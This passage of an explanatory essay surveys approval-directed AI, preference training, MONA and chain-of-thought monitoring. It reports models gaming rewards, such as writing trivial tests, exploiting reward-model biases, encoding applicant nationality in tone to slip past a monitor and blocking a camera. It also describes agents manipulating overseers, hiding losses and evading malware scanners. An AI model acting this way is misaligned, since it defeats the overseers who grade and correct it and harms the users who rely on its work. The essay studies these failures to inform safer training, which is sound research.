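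Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that a model can come to work like the first assistant. They trained a model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting many of these biases. The model also exploited others it had only read about. Habits formed by reward can't easily explain this, since training had not rewarded those responses. But the researchers designed the training to produce this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary preference training has the same effect.

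### Who judges the plan

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski explains why it might matter whether an agent consults its overseer when it acts, by comparing three kinds of agent. The first, standard in reinforcement learning, predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximize it. Such an agent has a reason to tamper with whatever delivers the reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

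The second kind, an observation-utility agent, judges every plan by its current utility function, a rule that scores how good a situation is. It would reject a plan to rewrite the function so that everything gets full marks, because the current function gives no credit for that change. But if the function measures how much a person likes something, the agent can still score well by changing the person. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading.

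Approval-directed agents, the third kind, seek human approval for each action, which makes the person part of the process that selects actions. Byrnes's 2026 essay draws a parallel between judging plans by the present utility function, which solves the easy problem, and judging them by the present human, which might solve the hard one.

Suppose an agent manages an investor's savings, has lost some of the money, and could hide the loss until after the investor's annual review of its work. If it picks the plan that will get the best review, hiding the loss looks attractive, because the investor won't know about it when he gives his rating. He is then part of the environment, and the agent can trick him like anyone else. If the agent instead chooses by the investor's present judgement of each plan, he considers the plan "hide the loss from the investor" and rejects it.

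This also addresses the problem Christiano acknowledged in his learning-from-examples version, where Arthur predicts the ratings of a later Hugh and may expect to have hacked him by then. The risk remains that the plan's description will mislead its reader. One reader of Christiano's essay imagined a perfect simulation of Hugh rating every action Arthur could take, and objected that the search would find an action whose description would brainwash him. Christiano answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the options, but admitted that a long enough search would still turn up actions that Hugh misjudges.

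### A stand-in for the overseer

No real person could fill the role Byrnes describes. The plans would be written in terms of the AI's model of the world, which people can't read, and there would be far too many to review. Byrnes estimates that a person considers several plans a second in daily life, or millions a year, and that getting useful amounts of work from advanced AI would involve billions or trillions. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which causes two problems.

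The first is that the substitute's judgment may differ from the person's. If it wrongly expects the investor not to mind a hidden loss, it will let the plan through without consulting him. The second is that the substitute limits the agent to what the overseer understands. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and wonders about exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". An imitation of its present supervisor can't evaluate the idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means. Demski had raised similar worries in 2018, asking how anyone could trust a learned model of human evaluation and how such agents could compete with ones that plan ahead. Christiano's answer to both was to make the overseer stronger in stages, which Byrnes doesn't believe would work.

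Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. For example, suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he doesn't want to get it by fooling him, because as soon as he thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The real Hugh would be impressed later, but that makes no difference. If Byrnes is right, at least one kind of general intelligence can sometimes be guided by imagined approval.

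The comparison also has the first problem. Alex acts on what he believes Hugh values, whether or not Hugh values it, and Byrnes allows that other motives may outweigh Alex's pride. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was trying to understand how brains produce this kind of motivation.

### A reward model the policy can't change

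Preference training falls somewhere between letting the agent trick its overseer and having the overseer judge its plans. The reward model is a learned stand-in for the raters, much like the one Byrnes describes. Engineers usually freeze it during reinforcement learning, so a response that would make a human rater more generous toward later responses can't change how the reward model scores them. In this respect preference training resembles Demski's observation-utility agent.

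The reward model is separate from the policy, though. It scores a response after the policy has written it, and the score changes only what the policy is likely to write in future. The reward model's mistakes therefore end up in the policy's weights. If the reward model overrates answers set out in numbered steps, the policy will learn to number its advice about carpets even when there is only one thing to do, although no rater asked for that.

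Freezing the reward model also protects it only until the next update. If developers collect new comparisons of the policy's responses, or use clicks from its users, people read what the policy wrote before they supply the data for the next reward model. The human is then part of the environment again, and responses that mislead raters can receive higher reward in the following round.

Demski also considers a machine trained to recognize successful bridge-building from examples that people have labelled. The machine might learn what a bridge is, or it might learn which situations people labelled as bridges, and the second will always fit the examples at least as well. This is a serious fault in a machine meant to build bridges, but much less of one in an approval-directed agent, which is supposed to predict what people would say about an action. A reward model therefore predicts roughly the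 right kind of thing for Christiano's purposes, but it falls short because its labels record quick ratings.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is a simple technique that uses predicted approval every time the system acts. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, and the policy needs no training on ratings, so a model that has only learned to imitate good answers can be part of a system that chooses by predicted approval. Best-of-n is the nearest practical match to the 2014 rule, although it considers only n options and predicts a rating that people give quickly.

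In the carpet example, the starting model wrote the careful answer C, which the reward model scores highest, 10% of the time. Best-of-n returns C unless none of the n samples is C, so the probability of C is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% for n = 4, 81% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 64. As n grows, the system behaves more like an agent that always takes the top-rated action.

Best-of-n also can't move far from the starting model unless n is large. It can only return a response that appears among its n samples, so it can make any response at most n times as likely as before. With n = 16, a response that the starting model writes once in a million attempts will reach users at most 16 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. The drift penalty in preference training doesn't put a fixed limit on how much more likely a response can become.

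The trouble comes from rare answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the carpet example has a fourth answer, D, which recommends a chemical that ruins the carpet but describes it so persuasively that the reward model scores it 3. An overseer who had thought about it would give it −3. The policy writes D once in a thousand attempts, which lowers the probability of the vague answer A from 0.7 to 0.699. The reward model gives the other answers the same scores as the overseer.

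| n | Chance of returning D | Average predicted score | Average score on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.06 | 1.69 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.23 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.63 | −1.16 |

Choosing among 16 answers works well, but choosing among 1,000 gives users something worse than a single unselected answer, even though the reward model's scores keep improving. This over-optimization gets worse as the system searches more thoroughly. A perfect search for the answer with the highest predicted approval, as in the 2014 rule, would return D every time.

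Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the standard for true quality and trained smaller ones to predict its ratings. When they optimized for a smaller model's score, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Optimization worked better when the predicting model was larger or trained on more comparisons. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf and colleagues explained this rise and fall mathematically for best-of-n and related methods, and proposed a way to choose n near the peak. Finding the peak requires a better measure of quality than the reward model, and for a chat assistant that usually means asking people again.

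These results concern the predictor, so they don't show that choosing by predicted approval is wrong in principle. Christiano's Hugh would have spotted the ruined carpet. But every practical version of the rule depends on a predictor, and these measurements are evidence of the first problem Byrnes describes.

### Whether training on approval is enough

Christiano came to think that a designer might not have to build in predictions of approval. In one added note he withdrew his doubts about black-box search. In another he wrote that he now believed researchers could aim for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, and that this was most like his learning-from-examples case. He had always thought that predicting approval was fairly easy. Even a weak reasoner, he wrote in 2014, can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. A policy that has learned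 many such lessons would avoid seizing control whether or not it was thinking of Hugh at the time.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses approval-based amplification, a scheme that relies on training of this kind. A person who can consult a copy of the model judges its outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that person approves of. Each output gets its own reward, so the training signal suits an agent that chooses each action only for the approval that action will receive.

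Hubinger doesn't think this signal is sufficient. The scheme directly rewards the model for fooling the person, which could make it more prone to deception or more likely to hide facts. He therefore adds a second training signal, in which the assisted person also inspects the model and estimates the chance that it will do something catastrophic. One thing to inspect for is whether the model chooses its output by some fixed standard or by the output's consequences. A footnote says that such a check could be used to produce approval-directed agents. By Hubinger's account, then, approval training might yield what Christiano wanted if the inspection succeeds, but otherwise the character of the resulting model is unknown. Chat training includes approval training, but nobody yet knows how to do the inspection reliably.

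Hubinger also mentions a way to weaken the incentive to fool people. The person could score an answer by how close it comes to what they would have done before seeing it. A persuasive argument then doesn't raise the score, but neither does a good idea that the person would never have had.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward isn't what a trained agent seeks. Reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to the rewarded behaviour, and those processes may have nothing to do with reward. A child who gets sweets for tidying her room may grow up tidy without ever thinking of sweets. By this argument, a chat model trained on approval for years could end up aiming for clear prose, or for nothing in particular, rather than for approval.

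Turner's objection undermines the inference that a model trained on people's approval therefore chooses by predicted approval. It is also rather reassuring, because a policy that isn't seeking approval has no motive to manipulate the people who give it. He went on to argue that designers shouldn't want agents that search for the plan an evaluator rates highest, since such agents have a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. On that view, condition (c) is a flaw in the 2014 proposal, and chat models may be better off not meeting it.

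How much the failure matters depends on what approval was meant to achieve. Trained habits are enough if the aim was good behaviour in familiar situations. But Christiano also wanted an agent that responds when its overseer changes his mind, and that does what he would most approve of in a situation nobody foresaw. A trained policy may manage this too, for instance by following an instruction to stop, but only if its habits extend to the new case. An agent that chooses by predicted approval can respond in both cases if its predictions are good.

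### Approval of the reasoning

Christiano proposed internal approval-direction, condition (e), partly to stop an agent from searching for its overseer's mistakes. One of his examples was a function in his own software that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "method A" or "method B", trained a model to predict his label, and had it ask him when it was unsure. An agent that met condition (e) would be built from parts like this model.

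A reader questioned whether internal approval would remove errors in Hugh's ratings or just move them down a level. For example, Hugh might approve of a harmless-looking step in a harmful search. Christiano later said that internal approval is "not really relevant for prosaic AGI", meaning advanced AI built by scaling up known methods. Chat models are built this way, so it would be harsh to fault them for not meeting condition (e).

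In any case, people couldn't rate most of their internal steps, which are enormous numbers of multiplications. Reasoning models changed this a little, because their chain of thought consists of intermediate steps in ordinary language. A developer could reward the reasoning that people or AI graders approve of. This would be the closest thing to condition (e) that current methods allow, but OpenAI has decided against it.

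OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. Earlier that year, OpenAI had explained in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT means chain of thought) that if the reward depends on the reasoning text, a model may learn to write misleading reasoning that satisfies the grader. For example, rewarding reasoning that looks well-intentioned could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving.

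In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule. A new automated system found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller Instant and mini models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that reviewed the post, mostly agreed with the analysis.

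In condition (e), Christiano wanted approval to govern the agent's internal steps, but a grader can reward only a written version of them. OpenAI keeps its graders away from that written version, so its policy doesn't necessarily contradict the condition. If a model can think one thing and write another, rewarding the text improves the text and may leave the thinking as it was. Christiano had noticed the same difficulty with ratings in general when he distinguished reported approval from real approval. His remedy assumed a designer who could attach approval to the real steps, and OpenAI's rule suggests that its researchers don't believe they can do this yet.

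Developers can still use approval of a model's reasoning to control what it does, as long as they keep that approval out of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious cases, so that developers can block a response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. The monitor is useful because the reasoning may reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. In Christiano's six-step procedure, the operator's verdict both stops a bad proposal and trains the proposer. OpenAI's rule separates these functions, because training the model on verdicts about its reasoning would gradually make the reasoning less informative.

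Even when graders don't see a model's reasoning, rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what appears in its chain of thought, and that some architectural changes help a model reason without writing anything down. Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that these are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. Any future attempt to rate a model's internal steps by reading them would become harder for the same reason.

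## The length of task that reward covers

Condition (d) requires that ratings of later actions carry no weight. Whether preference training meets it depends on what counts as an action, which could be a token, a response, a conversation, or a job in which the model runs hundreds of commands.

### What counts as one action

Preference training meets the condition if a whole response counts as one action, because nothing later in the conversation changes the response's score. David Lindner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Filan in 2025 that RLHF in its current form is "kind of MONA already", because people typically optimize for a single response. MONA is a training method that Lindner and his colleagues deliberately made short-sighted.

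Suppose a user says that her laptop won't start. The model can ask whether the charging light comes on, or it can list ten possible causes. The question would probably lead to a better answer on the next turn, but it gets no credit for that answer in training. It scores well only if a rater who doesn't see what follows thinks it worth asking. If raters find such questions annoying, the model will learn to write lists, even if conversations that begin with a question go better.

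The condition fails if each token counts as an action. A 300-word answer has about 400 tokens, and training credits each one with the score of the whole answer. A model can learn to open with "There are three reasons" because the list that follows scores well, even though no rater judged those words on their own. Preference training is therefore myopic between turns but not within a response. This is a minor failing, since an overseer can't usefully judge part of a word, but longer responses give the model more room to plan.

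Developers can also rate whole conversations and credit every turn with the rating. Liang and colleagues' evaluator, for example, compared complete shopper conversations. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Shani and colleagues' 2024 work on multi-turn reinforcement learning with preference feedback as an example of training over longer horizons.

Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the model receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could act on. A user's reply ends a step, as does the output of a command, so a ten-turn conversation contains ten actions and an hour of software repair may contain hundreds. Counting the whole conversation as one action would let chat training meet condition (d), but an hour of software repair would then count as one action too, and no training could fail the condition. The answer to a maths problem is one action, whether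 a rater or an answer key scores it. Condition (d) therefore separates short tasks from long ones, and does little to distinguish scores given by people from scores given by automated checks.

### Adding up approval

Crediting each action only with its own rating makes sense because people already consider an action's later effects when they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research on this. Knox and Stone optimized human feedback myopically in 2012, and MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that human feedback often reflects foresight. In a 2024 paper, Knox and others modelled the feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in the same situation.

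Suppose a woman teaches her dog to go to the door by saying "good" whenever it steps towards the door and nothing when it steps away. If the door is ten steps off, walking there earns the dog ten words of praise, while pacing back and forth for a hundred steps earns it fifty. A dog that picks each step for the praise it will get for that step walks to the door, but a dog that maximizes its total praise keeps pacing.

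### How MONA works

Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when the agent needs at least two steps that earn the high reward only in combination. They think this kind will be the hardest to detect in future systems, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations people have never seen.

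Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent, at step i, to maximize

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T)

Here r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An agent trained in this way on immediate results alone would see no point in the laptop question, so MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, adds a term:

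instantaneous reward(i) + approval(i)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She may take a long time over it, ask the agent to explain itself, or commission a research project. She must not look at what the action leads to, so any foresight that the training rewards comes from her.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A rater scores the tests for validity, and a computer scores the program by the share of those tests it passes. The model can write trivial tests that almost any program would pass, or thorough tests of which its program passes only half.

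| | Trivial tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score for the program | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| What ordinary RL credits to the tests (γ = 1) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| What MONA credits to the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary RL trains the model to write trivial tests, because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, trivial and thorough tests earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model towards trivial ones.

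It doesn't discourage trivial tests either, as Filan pointed out to Lindner. A model might write them simply because they are the shortest and easiest to write. Lindner answered that such ties in reward are unlikely in practice. In the experiment, a language model rated the tests, and although its instructions mentioned only correctness, he thought it probably also favoured more comprehensive ones. He conceded that the team had not run a version in which only correctness counted.

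If that rater gives trivial tests 0.9, MONA trains the model to write thorough ones, but trivial tests still earn more total reward under ordinary RL, 1.9 to 1.5. In the real experiment, the score for tests counted for only a tenth as much as the score for code, so trivial tests would earn more under ordinary RL, 1.0 to 0.6, even if the rater gave them 0 and thorough tests 1. Under MONA, a slight preference for thorough tests is enough if the rater is consistent.

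Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about incentives, using diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. In these diagrams, an agent has an incentive to control anything that its action affects and that in turn affects the quantity training maximizes. In ordinary RL, an action affects the next situation and, through it, all later ones, and all the later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, training does not maximize later rewards, so the incentive covers only the immediate result of the action, its instantaneous reward and its approval.

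The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a bad plan sound promising. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy in single replies. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a model may have picked up other aims elsewhere.

### Three experiments

The first experiment was a fuller version of the test-writing example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a program to pass them. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran each method ten times and gave both the same scores.

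After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote one that returned the list unchanged and tested it only on a list that was already in order. Later in training it wrote programs that returned a constant. For the sorting task, the model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. It earned less of the reward measured during training but did better on high-quality held-out tests. Both models had tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced this.

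In the second experiment, the model summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. Another copy of the model penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. That decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

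The model trained with ordinary RL scored almost perfectly, and the monitor found almost nothing. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance collapsed, so its decisions depended on nationality. Its summaries seem to have conveyed nationality through their tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having an extremely thin margin that needed careful consideration. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

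The monitor may have had little to do with why the model hid nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used an agent on a small grid instead of a language model, which made longer tasks possible. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers based the approval on how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position.

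The researchers then varied the training horizon, meaning the number of steps of future reward that training counted, from one to fifty. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still a range of horizons at which it was both competent and honest. Lindner said he had expected the errors to do more damage. He also called random errors a benign kind of mistake, and a steady bias in the overseer could be worse. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training it with MONA stopped it from doing so.

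These results are good evidence that adding up rewards across steps can cause the trouble, since the scores were the same for both methods in the language-model experiments. They are weaker evidence about how often it happens elsewhere, because the researchers built the tasks so that cheating would be rewarded, and Lindner agreed that nobody would train a coding agent this way. The researchers also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary RL to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders explored several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the result appears only in an appendix.

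### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a form of approval that looked sensible but failed. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Because the copy was frozen, the model could not develop a private code with it. Instead, the model learned to sway the copy with a gloomy or cheerful tone, and nationality soon affected the decisions again.

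Condition (d) therefore depends on condition (a). The training was still myopic, since each summary got credit only for its own approval, but that approval depended on the outcome, which created an incentive to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much the outcome affects it. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help her finish the task herself. But they would usually prefer her to judge how useful the action is without seeing what the agent does next, because judging a plan is easier than carrying it out.

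Asking a prediction market is riskier. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why they expected one. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out the whole task and assigns credit based on the final reward, which is ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues have the same worry about Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight, because they think it remedies single-step hacking but invites multi-step hacking.

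### MONA and the 2014 proposal

In the *MONA* paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that approval-directed agents set out "a similar conceptual target" to their own approval term. In a blog post with the same short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they drew on Christiano's proposals. In the comments, one of the paper's authors traced the idea to Christiano or his writings.

MONA is closer to Christiano's six-step procedure than to the 2014 rule, because it changes how training assigns credit but doesn't specify how the trained model chooses actions. It also keeps an instantaneous reward, which can come from a checked result. In the test-writing task, the model's program was scored on whether it passed tests, and no overseer judged it. A developer could therefore meet condition (d) while relying heavily on outcomes, as long as training never credits a step for a later outcome.

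Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is a real counterpart to Christiano's queen sacrifice. It baffled expert observers and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably not have found it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee thought about the move for a long time, and commentators found it unusual without dismissing it, so a panel of strong players might have rated it decently. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the experiment and saw reason for optimism because, in his own work, he often recognizes excellent research proposals that he would never have thought of.

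The theory partly supports him. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement, compared with none from imitating the expert.

Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and more likely to hack its reward, but there are exceptions. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the first path, for a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, for a total of −91.

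The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. Lindner would make each step as large as possible without letting the model cause a catastrophe, or set up one that people couldn't undo, within that step. His example was to let an agent do research for an hour and then judge its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it work for a day and judge the result. In the comments on the blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, discussed an agent that books restaurants on a computer. He would probably let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, and would group perhaps a hundred clicks into one step. This departs slightly from condition (a), because the overseer would see the next screen before judging, though not whether the user got a table.

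In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still notice and correct reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. They also warned against combining a monitor's penalties with full-length RL. An agent trained to make money might learn to send ransomware. If a scanner then penalized the agent for this, it might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it. They compared combining the two to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which breeds resistant bacteria.

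Shortly after the paper came out, a team member wrote that its core authors had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue the research. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that he most wanted to see realistic tests. He thought they had become much easier to run since the project began, when multi-step RL on language models barely worked.

### Ngo and Shah on myopic training

The case for MONA grew out of a 2020 argument about myopic training. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that such training would have major drawbacks and that nobody had shown clear safety benefits. Shah replied at length, and his later work on MONA tests part of that reply.

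Ngo objected that myopic training requires the overseer to foresee everything she wants the agent to learn. If an agent sends an email, a myopic trainer must decide at once whether it was good. An ordinary trainer can give no reward now and a high one when a friendly reply arrives, and the algorithm will credit the email. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if its designers had needed to understand the merits of each move first. Shah agreed that this was a real handicap, but he pointed out that when results take decades to appear, somebody has to predict them in any case. He preferred that people do it, with AI help, because nobody could yet trust the agent to judge what was good.

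Ngo also argued that the two kinds of training are equivalent in principle. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Now define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards behaves like one that maximizes approval one action at a time. Suppose an overseer gives an approval of 8 to emailing a customer and 6 to phoning him. The best action left after the email has an approval of 5, and the best one left after the call has an approval of 1. With γ at 1, the email gets a reward of 8 − 5 = 3, and the last action gets 5. The call gets a reward of 6 − 1 = 5, and the last action gets 1. The totals are 8 and 6, the same as the original approvals.

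Ngo concluded that a model trained myopically can need just as much long-term planning as any other. If approval depends on how an action will turn out in a year, the model that predicts approval best will think a year ahead. Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks myopically, and didn't regard myopic thinking as the main benefit of such training.

Shah gave a different defence, arguing that small errors in a reward can give catastrophic behaviour a high score, while small errors in approval probably won't lead an overseer to approve of it. If an agent gets points for collecting berries, almost any plan that gives it more power also gives it more berries. An overseer who wants berries can disapprove when the agent tries to take over the orchard. Shah also mentioned a boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles for points, which no one watching would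 have approved of. Ngo replied that an overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries will approve of gaining power too, and that a designer who notices the problem can also subtract points for it. Alex Turner, who joined the discussion, thought a dangerous plan would be less likely under approval, because many separate judgements would all have to favour it. Ngo doubted that the judgements were separate, since each one depends on whether the action will lead to the same result.

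The MONA experiments support Shah on the effect of errors. Both methods used test scores with the same fault, which did serious damage only when training added later rewards to those scores. This doesn't contradict Ngo's equivalence, which requires the designer to recalculate the rewards first. The experiments don't test his point about the effort this takes, because they used easy tasks where a rough judgement of each step was enough.

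Ngo's most original argument was that an overseer could be manipulated by predicting what an AI plans to do. In his example, an AI is trained to write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and it has planned a book that contains propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and if she predicts it in enough detail, the propaganda influences her. Ngo argued that predictions too vague to influence her would also be too vague for judging ambitious plans. For example, someone supervising the construction of a rocket would need to know why the agent was making particular bolts months before it used them.

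When Filan put the example to him, Lindner accepted that a policy like this could be optimal under myopic training. But he thought the example started with a model that already wanted to manipulate its overseer, and that training was unlikely to produce one, because the early steps of such a plan usually look odd or pointless. Filan tried to construct a case in which the AI didn't start with that aim. In his case, the AI makes a mildly intoxicating chemical by accident, and the overseer approves because she imagines enjoying it. The two agreed that an overseer would approve a dangerous plan only if she foresaw the high reward but didn't understand how the agent would get it. Lindner thought this would be rare, except with something like a prediction market.

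By the end, Shah and Ngo largely agreed that they were divided over whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. If they can't, Ngo saw little reason to judge an action before seeing its consequences. Shah thought people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and that an overseer with AI helpers could be smarter than the agent she was judging. Christiano's proposal relies on the same hope about the overseer.

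### Short episodes and long plans

Chat models might plan beyond a single response even if each response is scored separately. In an online exchange, one participant argued that RLHF makes models less myopic than ordinary text prediction does. A model scored on whole responses does better if it chooses each word for its effect on the finished text's score. A sufficiently capable model could work out a text that manipulates the rater and write it one token at a time.

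Another participant thought the contrast was superficial. Ordinary language models already produce text that looks planned, because they learn to predict text by people who plan ahead. RLHF mostly changes the task from predicting the next token to predicting the next token in a highly rated text. This participant accepted that RLHF would eventually lead to systems that try to fool raters, but saw that as a different problem from the one other participants feared most, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a goal later. A model that cared only about its score in the current episode would not pose that threat, but one with a distant goal could have a reason to behave well in training whether its episodes lasted for one reply or a whole day.

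Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this in their blog post, and credit the point largely to discussions like the one Ngo started. An agent trained with MONA might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to a plan. The training doesn't reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training for other reasons might also think of it. A chat model could do something similar in one reply by advising a user to save instructions that the model will read at the start of their next conversation.

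## What outcome-based training rewards, and how far it replaced preference training

The claim that developers abandoned approval-direction depends on two other premises: that outcome-based RL is not approval-directed, and that it replaced preference training. One could dispute the first by arguing that the people who choose the tasks and write the tests approve in advance any output that passes, even though no one judges each output.

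### From a task to a reward

Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, uses a simple mathematics problem: what is the sum of all the primes below 20? The answer is 77. Training on a problem like this takes four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and final answer. Nvidia, which publishes open models as well as making chips, used 16 attempts per problem for the model it describes in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).
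2. A program picks out each final answer and compares it with 77.
3. An attempt that ends in 77 gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0.
4. The training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

In step 4, GRPO weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so many developers keep only problems that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time.

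None of these steps rates the reasoning. One attempt might leave out 2 and 7, wrongly count 9 as a prime, and still reach 77, which earns the full reward. Another might list all eight primes correctly, make a mistake in the last addition, and earn nothing. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, object to checked rewards partly for this reason.

For code, the RLHF Book gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. A computer runs it on 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. Some developers give a reward only if every test passes, and others give partial credit. A program that returns 55 when the input is 10 and otherwise returns the input passes all three tests but is wrong for most other numbers. Real test sets are larger, but they can't cover every input either.

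A reward of 1 or 0 gives this trick the same score as a real solution. If training penalizes drift from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the proportions among passing answers don't change. Suppose that on an easy task the starting model writes an honest solution 30% of the time and a passing trick 1% of the time. Once training has removed nearly all the failures, about 3% of its answers are tricks. On a hard task, where it starts with 0.1% honest solutions and 1% tricks, about 91% of its answers end up as tricks. A checker that works well on easy tasks can therefore lead to mostly tricks on hard ones.

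Developers often drop the drift penalty in this kind of training. Lambert says they usually set β to 0 for single maths answers, because checked rewards are harder to over-optimize, though some have brought a similar term back for long jobs. The Chinese company Z.ai removed the penalty in *GLM-5* (2026) to speed up improvement. With β at 0, the score alone determines which answers are best, as in the 2014 rule, but it does not distinguish among the great many answers that tie for the top score.

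### Single answers and long jobs

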